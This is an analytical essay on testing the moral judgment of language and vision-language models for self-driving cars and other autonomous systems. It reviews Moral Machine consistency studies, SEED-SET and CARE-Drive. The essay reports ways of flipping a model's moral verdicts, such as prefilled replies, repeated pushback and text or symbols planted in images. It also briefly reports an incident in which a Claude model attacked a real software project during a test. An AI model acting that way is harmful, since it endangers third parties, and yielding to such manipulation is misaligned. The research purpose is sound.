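A model that approves of an action should say yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?" Huang measured departures from this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is perfect consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, scored −0.91, meaning it answered "no" to both questions most of the time. Most of this bias was toward the word "no" itself, and the rest came from the order in which the options appeared.

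GPT-5.6-Luna scored −0.08 on this check, which made it look almost perfectly consistent. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and balanced their order. The model still leaned towards whichever answer affirmed the proposal in the question, by 0.42 on the same scale. Reversing the question alone would not have revealed this.

Huang also got around this problem by having models state their decisions in their own words and using another model to classify the statements. The classifications agreed closely with ratings that each model gave on numerical scales (the median correlation was 0.87), and two classifying models agreed 99.3% of the time. So newer models do seem to have fairly stable positions on these dilemmas, though those positions could still be wrong. The one-word format that most Moral Machine studies use is a poor way to find a model's position.

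### Choices that no score can represent

An ethical score requires judgments that are repeatable and don't form a cycle. If a judge finds action A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no set of numbers can represent those judgments, because A would have to score worse than itself.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for such circles in November. Each model read pairs of short stories about violations of different values, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care, and picked the worse violation. The models all judged six sets of stories, each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices in total.

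For 36 of the 60 sets, the model followed a single ranking at least half the time for every pair. Only 8 sets passed when the threshold was raised to 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing at 50% and 6 at 90%. Presenting each pair in the opposite order changed the ranking, or the pattern of circular preferences, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models now had a clear ranking much like the human one, with physical care at the top and loyalty at or near the bottom. But for three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. This casts doubt on the Moral Machine comparisons too, because an AMCE is an average over thousands of scenarios. A model could come close to the human averages without having a stable order of priorities in a particular crash.

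The researchers read each model's first word before it could reason, which probably made the models look worse. With time to reason, GPT-5.2 might well have been more consistent. An outside assessor would have that time, although a car that had to decide in a tenth of a second would not.

### Delphi and the problem of whose judgment it is

Delphi was an early attempt at a general moral judge. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put it online in 2021 after training it on about 1.7 million moral judgments, many of them from crowdworkers. It could handle some subtle differences. For example, it approved of killing a bear to save your child but disapproved of killing one to please your child.

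Visitors soon found that they could change Delphi's verdicts by rewording a question, for instance by adding that a terrible act would make everyone happy. Zeerak Talat and other critics objected to the project itself because, they argued, it turned crowdworkers' reactions into pronouncements about what people ought to do, although the crowdworkers did not represent everyone affected. Oh and Demberg mention a later study that found liberal Western leanings in Delphi, such as a tendency to put autonomy above community.

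*Beyond Verdicts*, a paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar at a major AI conference in 2026, took the objection further. They reviewed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compare the models' answers with supposedly correct ones. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so better sampling would not produce a ground truth. Different ways of combining people's judgments would also give different answers, and some combinations would be inconsistent.

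They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts stay within the range of reasonable opinion, whether it gives good reasons that really explain the verdict, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. Consistency is the easiest of these to test, and most of the problems that Oh and Demberg, Huang, and Wasson and colleagues found were with consistency. None of the 69 papers checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict.

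### Finding the relevant facts unaided

Snoswell and colleagues found another weakness in 68 of the 69 papers, which gave the models cases where someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work and testing the model on the last 1%. The Moral Machine prompts are an extreme example, since they state only each victim's age, sex and conduct.

Members of the same research group had tested models without this help in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov and colleagues, 2025). They first used standard cases from published collections, then wrote new ones that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. They compared the models with ordinary people and professional philosophers.

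MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* found that GPT-4o beat non-experts on four of five measures of moral competence on the standard cases. Several models did significantly worse than people on the new cases, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to identify the important facts dropped sharply.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a test in which eight newer models listed the morally relevant features of a case, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The number of features listed often changed, but their meaning stayed much the same. This is good evidence that distractions no longer disrupt models easily. But a model that overlooked the same important fact every time would also pass, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

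Even the cluttered written cases are too easy as a test of a moral judge for a car. The judge would have to detect from video, without a written description, that a cyclist is wobbling or that a ball has rolled out between parked cars.

### Overturning a verdict

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, come closer to what such a judge would need. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models from seven families on pictures paired with questions, such as whether the behaviour shown was morally wrong. They then tried five ways of changing a model's verdict without changing the moral facts.

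| What the researchers did | Average share of verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Made the model's reply begin with the opposite verdict | 62.8% |
| Told the model it was wrong, up to five times | 59.1% |
| Added an invented cultural, historical or legal justification | 42.5% |
| Wrote such a justification inside the image | 24.7% |
| Added a symbol to the image, such as a green tick | 12.5% |

The average over all five was 40.3%. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL changed its verdict 52.6% of the time, compared with 39.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

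The headline figure overstates the danger for a car, because its two largest components require someone to write the start of the model's reply or argue with the model, which few pedestrians could do. The changes to images are more worrying, since anyone can put words or symbols beside a road. All the models had 38 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

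*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave models Moral Machine dilemmas and let them defer to a human, which they did 68 to 100% of the time. The researchers consider this appropriate when no answer is objectively correct. Deferring would suit a design review better than a motion planner. The models may also be deferring almost automatically, since most did so on nearly every dilemma, which would not help a reviewer tell the hard dilemmas from the easy ones.

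### Verdicts and conduct

Wasson and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the relevant moral considerations). According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue in *Nature* that competence would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when people use it widely.

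Good answers to moral questions are weak evidence even of how the same model will behave. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that models understand morality far better than they act on it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes asking six models three separate questions: what would be right, what people would do and what the model itself would decide. But a model might not act on its answer to the last question when it has tools and a task to finish.

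The UK AI Security Institute found a gap between a model's moral judgments and its actions in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. The model often called such an attack harmful when researchers asked about it separately. But in replays of the test, it attacked just as often after being told that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise.

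## SEED-SET, an automated search for ethical failures

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates both the choice of test cases and the judging. A simulator measures what happens, a stakeholder says in advance which results matter, and a language model only has to pick which of two sets of measurements better fits that description. This is much easier for the model than judging a self-driving car directly, which would require it to notice what matters in a scene and decide how much it matters. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the defence company Saab published the method in March 2026, with partial funding from the US military research agency DARPA.

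Engineers can write rules only against failures they have imagined. Chuchu Fan, the senior researcher, said in MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* that the team wanted "a more systematic way to discover the unknown unknowns". *Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas* (2022) had earlier proposed a narrower search. It would use a simulator to find the most likely paths to a dilemma, defined as a moment when every action breaks some ethical rule, so that the machine could avoid those paths. Someone has to write all the rules before the search can start, and Parashar and colleagues object that such searches also need a great many simulations.

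### Two models and a judge

A SEED-SET run starts with ten random comparisons. After that, each round has four steps:

1. The software picks two new scenarios.
2. A simulator runs both and records measurable outcomes, such as cost.
3. A language model reads the two sets of outcomes and the stakeholder's criteria, and answers "1" or "2".
4. The software updates two statistical models and starts again.

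Both statistical models are Gaussian processes, which give a prediction for any input and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is small near cases already tried and grows with distance from them.

The outcome model predicts a scenario's outcomes from its settings. The preference model takes those outcomes and predicts a score for how much the stakeholder would like them. Nobody ever states this score. The software infers it from the judge's choices, using

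P(1 over 2) = Φ((h₁ − h₂) / (√2 λ))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two scores, λ is the noise in the judge's answers, and Φ is the standard normal curve that turns the difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of √2 λ gives 84%.

Stacking the models saves effort because the preference model learns from a scenario's outcomes instead of its settings. On the larger of the two test grids, a scenario has 40 settings but only four outcomes. *LILO* (2025), which describes a similar search, gives some independent support for asking for choices instead of scores. It reports that a language model's pairwise choices gave more reliable estimates than its numerical scores.

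To pick the next pair, the software looks for scenarios with the highest total of three terms:

V = information about outcomes + information about preferences + expected score

The first term is large where the outcome model is uncertain. *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, the team's explainer, gives this term as ½ Σ log(1 + σ²/η²), where σ is the model's uncertainty about an outcome and η is the measurement noise. An outcome adds about 0.80 if its uncertainty is twice the noise, and about 0.11 if its uncertainty is half the noise. The second term is large where the preference model can't reliably predict which outcome the judge would choose. The third favours scenarios that the judge will probably like.

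The formula has no weights, so the balance between exploring and chasing high scores depends on the scale of the preference score.

### Choosing between two power-grid plans

In the main experiment, a scenario is a plan for placing small energy sources, such as batteries and solar equipment, on an electricity network. The judge's instructions mention four outcomes but use only two: cost and Priority, which measures how well the plan serves rural and other underserved areas. The judge should prefer the plan with higher Priority, or the cheaper plan if their Priority scores are within 0.5 of each other.

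The numbers in this table are invented. Plans A and B differ in Priority by 0.3, which is within the threshold, so the judge should pick B because it costs less. The preference model then raises its score for outcomes like B's, and the next round is more likely to try plans that save money at a small loss to underserved areas.

| Plan | Priority | Cost | Priority − ½ Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
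| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A third plan, C, beats B for the same reason that B beat A. But A and C differ by 0.6, so Priority determines the choice and A beats C. A judge who follows the instructions perfectly therefore makes circular choices. No set of scores can fit all of these choices, so the preference model can only fit them approximately, treating some as noise.

The last column gives scores from the formula that Parashar and colleagues use to check their results. The formula ranks A first and C last, so it disagrees with the stated rule on two of the three pairs. How often this happens in a real run depends on how far apart the plans are, and the paper gives no figure. Such disagreements probably do little harm to a search for interesting cases, but they mean that a plan with a high score only roughly matches what the stakeholder asked for.

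### Power grids, fires and school streets

Parashar and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, running each experiment five times from different random starting points.

| Task | What the search varies | Outcomes recorded | What the judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid with 5 or 30 junctions | Place and settings of energy sources | Even voltage, cost, priority, resilience | High priority, then low cost |
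| Drone fighting a fire | Positions of buildings, density of trees | Damage from retardant, damage from fire, risk of spread | High retardant damage and high risk of spread |
| Traffic routing | Start and destination | Exposure of schools and pedestrians, length of route | High values of both |

A high score on the power grid task means the stakeholder would welcome the plan, but on the other two tasks it means the test is harsh, because their instructions ask for damage and difficulty.

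So the grid experiments searched for good plans rather than failures. MIT News gives the example of a power system that favours richer districts at peak times and leaves poorer ones open to blackouts. To look for that, someone would have to reverse the judge's instructions. The search also places the energy sources itself, so it doesn't examine another decision-maker's plans.

Parashar and colleagues compared SEED-SET with random sampling, a single Gaussian process that predicts preferences directly from the settings, and two methods that learn a boundary between preferred and rejected scenarios. On the smaller grid, they also tried four versions of BOPE, an earlier method that separates learning preferences from running experiments. SEED-SET reached the highest scores throughout. The single Gaussian process beat random sampling on the small grid but failed on the large one, and in the routing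 task it got stuck on moderately good cases. One version of BOPE followed a similar course to SEED-SET but levelled off at a lower score. The two boundary methods failed on both grids, but they are a weak comparison because they are designed to predict choices accurately, not to generate high-scoring cases.

In the fire task, the team also tested the selection formula with parts removed. The third term alone did better than the first two alone, and all three together did slightly better still.

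SEED-SET found up to twice as many "optimal" test cases as the other methods. According to the team's explainer, "optimal" means in the top tenth by the checking formula. The other main result, 1.25 times the coverage, is less impressive than it sounds, because Parashar and colleagues measure coverage by the standard deviation of the settings tried. Settings drawn evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29, and a search can exceed that only by trying more extreme values, which it could do while still missing most of the middle of the range.

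The fire task also tests less of the drone's judgment than one would expect. For each building, the drone decides whether to spray a chemical retardant or keep looking. But the risk of spread, one of the judge's two criteria, is calculated from the distances between buildings, regardless of what the drone decides. The drone also flies the same circle every time, and the museum is outside the drone's view in all three example maps.

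The routing experiment scores streets chosen before the trip by how close they pass to schools and crowds. It likewise doesn't test how a car drives, such as what it does when a child steps off the kerb. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, do test the car's manoeuvres, using fixed relations instead of a proxy judge. Their software runs a simulated crash, changes one feature and checks whether the car's behaviour changes or stays the same, as the relation requires. For example, changing a pedestrian's age should make no difference, and a car should be less likely to hit a person than an animal.

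At speeds such as 100 km/h, the driving system built into a commercial simulator tended to hit a child in the left lane rather than an adult straight ahead. In another scene it hit a pedestrian rather than a boar. Tang and colleagues don't report swapping the victims' places, so the car may have just tended to steer one way. Fixed relations also still contain moral opinions. One of the team's relations requires the car to be more likely to hit pedestrians who are breaking traffic rules than those who are obeying them, a requirement many people would reject.

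### Checks on the proxy judge

Parashar and colleagues use a language model because experts are expensive and may be biased. Parashar also told MIT News that people grow tired and inconsistent after hundreds or thousands of scenarios. *LLM-Based Community Surveys for Operational Decision Making in Interconnected Utility Infrastructures* (Okeukwu-Ogbonnaya, Amatapu and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses invented personas to decide which utilities to repair first after a disaster, because real surveys are slow and costly. Parashar and colleagues cite *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) as their precedent, but it is further from ethics because its proxies represent auction bidders, who want things for themselves.

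The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. To see how much the results depended on the judge, the team repeated the fire task with the models o3 and o3-mini, with two vaguer prompts, and with five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

| Variation | Average score over the last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Original set-up | 5.23 ± 0.56 |
| Other prompts | 5.26 ± 0.57 |
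| Other models | 5.37 ± 0.56 |
| Other temperatures | 5.40 ± 0.58 |

The search evidently produces similar results with any of these judges. But the judge's task was to prefer higher values of two numbers, and capable models are unlikely to disagree much about that.

In a second check, on the power grid, Parashar and colleagues treated each outcome as a player in a tournament. The language model picked the winner of every match, and the researchers calculated ratings from the results with TrueSkill, a system made for video games. The ratings rose and fell roughly as the checking formula did, which supports the formula as a summary of the model's choices. The check can't show whether a person with the same criteria would have chosen the same way, because the model picked every winner.

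The SEED-SET team doesn't report swapping the order of the two outcomes, which is surprising because language models often favour whichever option comes first or second. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had models play patients, physicians and managers and choose between two ways of running an emergency department. The choices depended largely on which option came first. Differences in waiting time and opening hours helped to predict the choice better than order alone in only two of the six combinations of model and role. Those were locally run Qwen models that had to weigh the options from a role, whereas GPT-4o had an explicit rule in SEED-SET, so its choices may well have been steadier. A swap test would easily settle this. The SEED-SET team's explainer nevertheless lists freedom from "self-inconsistency"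 among the advantages of language models over people.

A few lines of code could apply an explicit rule such as "Priority first, then Cost" without errors, so the rule doesn't need a language model. A proxy judge is useful when the criteria are too vague to program, and Parashar and colleagues tried one such case. They asked the model for a fair compromise among policymakers and a community advocate, who both cared about even voltage and priority areas, a market operator who cared about cost, and a utility operator who cared about resilience and cost. When they removed cost from the utility operator's list, the search moved to plans with much higher cost and better service for underserved areas. The model clearly responded to its instructions, but there was no formula to check whether the compromise was fair. The numerical checks therefore cover only cases that don't need a language model.

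Only one test involved real people's choices, and it was not about ethics. The team showed the model data on 12 travellers between Sydney and Melbourne and asked which of two invented travellers was more likely to fly. The travellers it picked resembled real air passengers in travel time and party size, but their average wait was 86.9, compared with 46.5 in the real data, and their income was about 50% higher. Parashar and colleagues attribute these differences to the simulator generating too many long waits and high incomes. This is plausible, but it leaves unknown how accurately the model judges.

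GPT-4o is also an old model. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, and under OpenAI's retirement schedule developers lose access to it on 14 January 2027 and to o3 on 11 December 2026. A newer model would probably follow such simple criteria at least as well, but anyone repeating the experiments will soon need a different judge and have to redo the checks.

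### Fixed preferences, honest stakeholders, known outcomes

SEED-SET assumes that each stakeholder has a fixed set of preferences. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's moral preferences stay fixed by asking them which of two patients should get a kidney, repeating some questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost never changed their answers on easy cases, but they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time on controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on every repeated question.

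Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of cases, and models from two different people agreed on about 73%. Part of the disagreement comes from the fitting, since models fitted to sessions generated by a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time. Even so, a person's judgments seem to differ between sessions nearly as much as they differ from another person's.

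A search that builds on a stakeholder's earlier answers can waste effort if the stakeholder's preferences change. In simulations, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that using earlier answers to choose questions could work no better than choosing them at random when preferences changed drastically and depended on ten features. With five features, the better of their two methods recovered quickly. This is encouraging for SEED-SET, whose preference model uses only two to four outcomes in the three main tasks.

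In a way, a language model with a fixed prompt avoids the problem of changing preferences, because the preferences about kidneys or power lines in its prompt stay the same. But the search learns those preferences, and it has no way to detect whether the community advocate who supplied them later changes their mind.

Parashar and colleagues make the more awkward assumption that users report their true preferences. Their test with four stakeholders shows why someone might not, since adding cost to one party's list was enough to shift the plans away from underserved areas. If another stakeholder had already listed cost, a utility company would gain by listing it too, whether or not it cared about cost.

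Finally, the method assumes that someone has listed all the relevant outcomes beforehand. Parashar and colleagues concede that an incomplete list can make the testing inaccurate. Their fire task, for example, includes homes and food courts but no outcome for injured people, so a drone that sprayed retardant over a crowd would lose marks only for the chemical damage to the buildings. The "unknown unknowns" that SEED-SET can find are unexpected combinations of known outcomes, so no amount of searching will reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, accuracy likewise fell as the number of missing features grew.

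### What "ethical alignment" means here

Parashar and colleagues ran SEED-SET on the larger grid for two stakeholders, one who mainly wanted service for priority areas and one who mainly wanted low cost. The best plan for the first served priority areas well at a high cost, while the best plan for the second was cheap but served those areas poorly. Each plan counts as ethically aligned by its own stakeholder's standard.

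The term therefore means agreement with the supplied criteria, as the language model applies them. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they make "no recommendations or comments on the correctness of any ethical criteria". Someone who wanted the richest districts to get the most reliable power could enter that as a criterion and also get high scores, just as a model checker can prove that a robot obeys a bad ranking. A more accurate label for the score would be "fit with the market operator's wishes", or with the wishes of whoever supplied the criteria. A reader would learn very little from a company's report that its system was 90% aligned unless the report also gave the criteria.

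### Scenarios for people to review

The case for SEED-SET is much stronger if nobody treats its scores as verdicts. The team's explainer says that the tool "does not decide whether a system is ethical" and that the judgment remains with people. The larger grid has over a million (2²⁰) ways to place the energy sources, before anyone chooses their settings. A review board can't look at them all, and a small random sample would probably miss the rare bad ones.

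Used this way, the search can work even if GPT-4o is a mediocre judge. If it finds a plan that leaves a rural district with unstable voltage, reviewers can look at the simulated voltages and decide for themselves whether that is acceptable, regardless of why GPT-4o picked the plan. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of their time. A missed failure is worse, because the reviewers never see it. The search can therefore reveal failures, but finding none is little evidence that the system is safe to use.

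Reviewers could reduce the danger by running the search several times with different stakeholders' criteria, including hostile ones that reward the worst outcomes. They could also replace the language model with a human survey for part of the run, which the design allows.

The team had not done a user study by the time MIT News described the work in April 2026, so it is still unknown whether SEED-SET would improve real decisions. A useful study would compare how many serious problems reviewers find in SEED-SET's scenarios with how many other reviewers find in the same number of random ones.

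## CARE-Drive, a test of whether reasons change a driving decision

SEED-SET scores what happens in a scenario, so a machine can score well for bad reasons. A car might wait behind a cyclist only because its software mistook the cyclist for a parked van. In February 2026, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues at Delft University of Technology proposed *CARE-Drive*, a test of the reasons themselves. It gives a vision-language model the same driving decision with and without a list of human reasons, and checks whether the model's choice changes.

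### Meaningful human control and tracking

The test is based on the idea of meaningful human control, which began in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The first, tracing, requires that responsibility for the system's behaviour lead back to at least one human. The second, tracking, requires the behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Meaningful human control* (2021) compares tracking to the way mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature.

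*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defines tracking more exactly. A system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. For example, a car that slows at a crossing tracks pedestrians' safety only if it would have kept its speed with nobody there. The reasons that count are normative ones, meaning those that actually favour an action, not whatever happens to motivate the person in charge. A car can track some reasons and miss others, such as when it yields and merges well but ignores its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

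Tracking is hard to judge in language models because they produce reasons easily. A model can write that it waited to keep the cyclist safe when something else in the prompt determined its choice. Earlier research has found language models giving such after-the-fact explanations. CARE-Drive therefore tests the choice itself and gives no credit for a convincing explanation.

### A cyclist and two solid lines

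The test case comes from a video in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving software follows a cyclist for a long time on a narrow two-way road. The opposite lane is empty, but double solid lines forbid crossing into it. The model must choose between staying behind, which delays the passenger and can make the cyclist uneasy, and overtaking, which breaks the law. Gerdes and Thornton handled a very similar choice by assigning a penalty to crossing the line.

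The model receives a still image from a driving simulator and a description of the scene. A cyclist is 10 metres ahead, riding at 13 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. One of the two prompts compared also lists thirteen kinds of reason, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort and fairness, with instructions to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the other reasons against each other.

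### Calibrating the prompt

In the first stage, Suryana and colleagues looked for a model and prompt that reliably gave the experts' preferred answer, which they took to be overtaking. They tested three OpenAI models on a scene in which the car had been behind the cyclist for 24 seconds and there was no other traffic. The prompts asked for a direct decision, step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), or a comparison of the benefits and risks of both options (tree of thought). The table shows how many times each model overtook in 30 runs.

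| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, direct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons, direct | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, chain of thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, tree of thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, the models always waited, and Suryana and colleagues report the same result for the two longer kinds of prompt. With the reasons, the models overtook in 167 of 270 runs.

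The team then tried GPT-4.1 in two more situations, and either let it explain itself at any length or limited it to a few sentences. These are the percentages of runs in which it overtook:

| Situation | Chain, no limit | Tree, no limit | Chain, short | Tree, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other traffic | 50 | 77 | 97 | 97 |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds away | 30 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle behind, nothing oncoming | 17 | 40 | 10 | 3 |

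Suryana and colleagues chose tree of thought for the second stage, largely because it overtook so often with a car approaching, which they count as agreement with the experts. A gap of 8.5 seconds is generous, since drivers in one road study passed cyclists with an average of 3.3 seconds to spare. But an approaching car can't make overtaking safer, and the chosen set-up overtook at least as often when a car was approaching as when none was.

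### Which facts moved the decision

The second stage always includes the reasons and shows the image with the oncoming car. The text varies the time to collision with that car, whether a vehicle is waiting behind, whether the passenger is in a hurry, and how long the car has followed the cyclist. Together with the limit on explanation length, these factors make 120 combinations, each run 30 times.

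Suryana and colleagues summarised the answers with a logit model:

P(overtake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −1.953 + 3.015T + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184L

T is the time to collision, scaled so that 1.7 seconds is 0 and 8.5 seconds is 1. F is the following time, scaled so that 12 seconds is 0 and 24 seconds is 1. B is 1 if there is a vehicle behind, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if there is a limit on the explanation. Otherwise they are 0. With all five variables at 0, the predicted chance of overtaking is 12.4%. In the table, only one factor changes at a time.

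| Change | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Time to collision rises to 8.5 seconds | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Following time rises to 24 seconds | 11.9% (no significant effect) |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model's response to time to collision is consistent with putting safety first. Waiting longer made no difference, although the list of reasons included efficiency and comfort. The passenger's hurry moved the decision in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. One could defend that response, because being late for work is a poor reason to cross a double line. The test would be stronger if the researchers had agreed with the experts beforehand on which way each fact should move the decision.

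The limit on answer length had the largest effect, although the number of sentences a model may write is no reason for or against passing a cyclist. For a car with an 8.5-second gap, the limit cut the predicted chance of overtaking from 74% to 4%. On the empty road, it made overtaking more common. Short answers may leave too little room to weigh the reasons, but that alone may not explain these opposite effects.

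The effect of a vehicle behind is just as puzzling. It increased overtaking in the second stage, which Suryana and colleagues interpret as a response to social pressure. But in the calibration runs, with no oncoming vehicle, it reduced overtaking from 77% to 40%, and from 97% to 3% when answers were short. A single coefficient can't represent an effect that changes direction. The formula is also inaccurate for some dangerous cases, predicting overtaking 12% to 35% of the time when the model almost never overtook.

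Long answers are too slow for driving. With the oncoming car, the chosen prompt took 19.6 seconds on average, and by then that car would have gone past. The team therefore used short answers, which took about five seconds, for a trial in the CARLA driving simulator. The simulated car overtook on the empty road and waited when another car was coming. That is sensible driving, but tree of thought was chosen because it did the opposite with oncoming traffic.

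### Who the experts were

The reference answer comes from interviews with 18 specialists. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes the interviews in detail. Twelve of the specialists worked in universities and six in industry, in fields such as motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. The researchers found them through their own networks and by referral.

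*CARE-Drive* reports that a clear majority of the experts recommended overtaking, but the interviewers had shown them the scene and asked them to predict what the people in it would do next. Some experts also said what the car should do. The interview article names six who thought it should overtake and one, the only legal specialist, who thought it should follow. The six are a clear majority of those who gave an opinion, but only a third of the panel. Elsewhere, the article cites one of the six as an advocate of strict rule-following.

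Those who favoured overtaking argued that a car stuck behind a cyclist frustrates other drivers, tempts them into risks and makes the cyclist nervous. Several others expected the human driver to lose patience and take over. One said that British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. CARE-Drive's cyclist rides at about 8 mph, so overtaking would not break the law under that rule.

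All 18 experts saw an empty opposite lane, so their answers cannot show that overtaking towards an oncoming car is right. Later in the same interviews, the researchers asked the experts to rank staying behind, squeezing past within the lane and passing in the opposite lane. Those rankings may be better evidence, but the article leaves them for future work.

### Reasons or permission

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agreement with the experts comes from calibration, because they kept the prompt that produced the most agreement. Calibration doesn't explain the whole shift, since GPT-4.1 went from 0 to 20 overtakes out of 30 with the plainest prompt, before the team had selected one.

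It is less clear how the added text influenced the model. The text presented legality as one consideration to weigh against comfort and efficiency. An employee who hears this from a manager will probably break more rules, and may do so without thinking about any particular reason. The list may likewise have acted as permission for the model to break rules. Suryana and colleagues call the reasons neutral because they don't include the answer, but the list came from the same interviews as the answer.

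The team could separate the two explanations by changing the reasons one at a time. If the model responds to the cyclist's comfort, removing that reason should make it less likely to overtake after a long wait but have little effect after a short one. Adding an equally long list that favours caution would also help. The experiment used either all thirteen reasons or none, and the second stage always used all thirteen.

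Suryana and colleagues do not claim a causal link between reasons and decisions. They could have claimed that the added text caused the change, because the prompts differed in nothing else. But the content of the reasons may not be responsible, since nearly any change to a prompt can alter a language model's output. In the work on moral dilemmas, changing only the labels did so. The results also come from one traffic scene and, in the second stage, one model. The team left out newer models such as GPT-5.2 because of cost and access.

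### Whether the model looks at the road

CARE-Drive's second stage varied the facts only in the text. The image stayed the same whether the oncoming car was described as 1.7 or 8.5 seconds away, so a model that ignored the image could have produced all of these results.

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, tested in November whether vision-language models use the road image when they give driving advice. They asked six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights, once with the road image and once with a blank one. The models often gave confident advice without the road image, and some of their explanations described hazards the models had not been shown.

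The researchers also edited clear scenes to add fog, rain or snow. On average, the models changed 29.2% of their answers, with a range of 13.4% to 39.3%. Gangisetty and colleagues consider this too low, but that is hard to judge because the figure counts all changes, right or wrong, and fog shouldn't alter the answer to every question. The results for negation are easier to interpret. On the weather questions, five of the six models did no better than about chance when the researchers added a "not", although rewording a question without altering its meaning usually didn't change the answer.

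GPT-4.1, which was not tested, may well use images better than the much smaller models that were. Rerunning CARE-Drive with a blank image would show whether the image affected its results.

### Changing the reasons a model gives itself

CARE-Drive changes the reasons people give a model. Changing the reasons the model writes for itself is a more direct check on after-the-fact explanation. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, using four driving models that write out their reasoning and then produce a path. They kept the camera images fixed, changed the reasoning and measured how far the path moved, after subtracting the movement caused by a paraphrase.

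Replacing the written decision of Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 with a different one moved its path by 0.64 metres on average. Blanking its cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, about five times as far. AutoVLA's path moved 0.26 metres when the researchers changed the decision and 0.67 metres when they deleted the reasoning altogether, so the presence of the text affected its path more than the content did.

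Yet AutoVLA's explanations matched its driving well. When they described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. For Alpamayo-1.5, the figure was 71 of 155. Part of that gap may come from the measure, since a small move to the right on a road that bends left could count as a contradiction. Still, someone who only compared explanations with driving would trust AutoVLA's, even though rewriting them hardly affects what it does.

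Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that giving Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasoning did not change its path, but they tested this in only one scene. Across 13 models, they found almost no correlation between how well a model answered questions about cause and effect in traffic and how well it predicted a path. Training may strengthen the link between a model's reasoning and its driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports that rewarding a driving model for faithful reasoning made it 1.6 times as responsive to rare, altered scenarios as a leading model.

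### Confucian principles for a driving model

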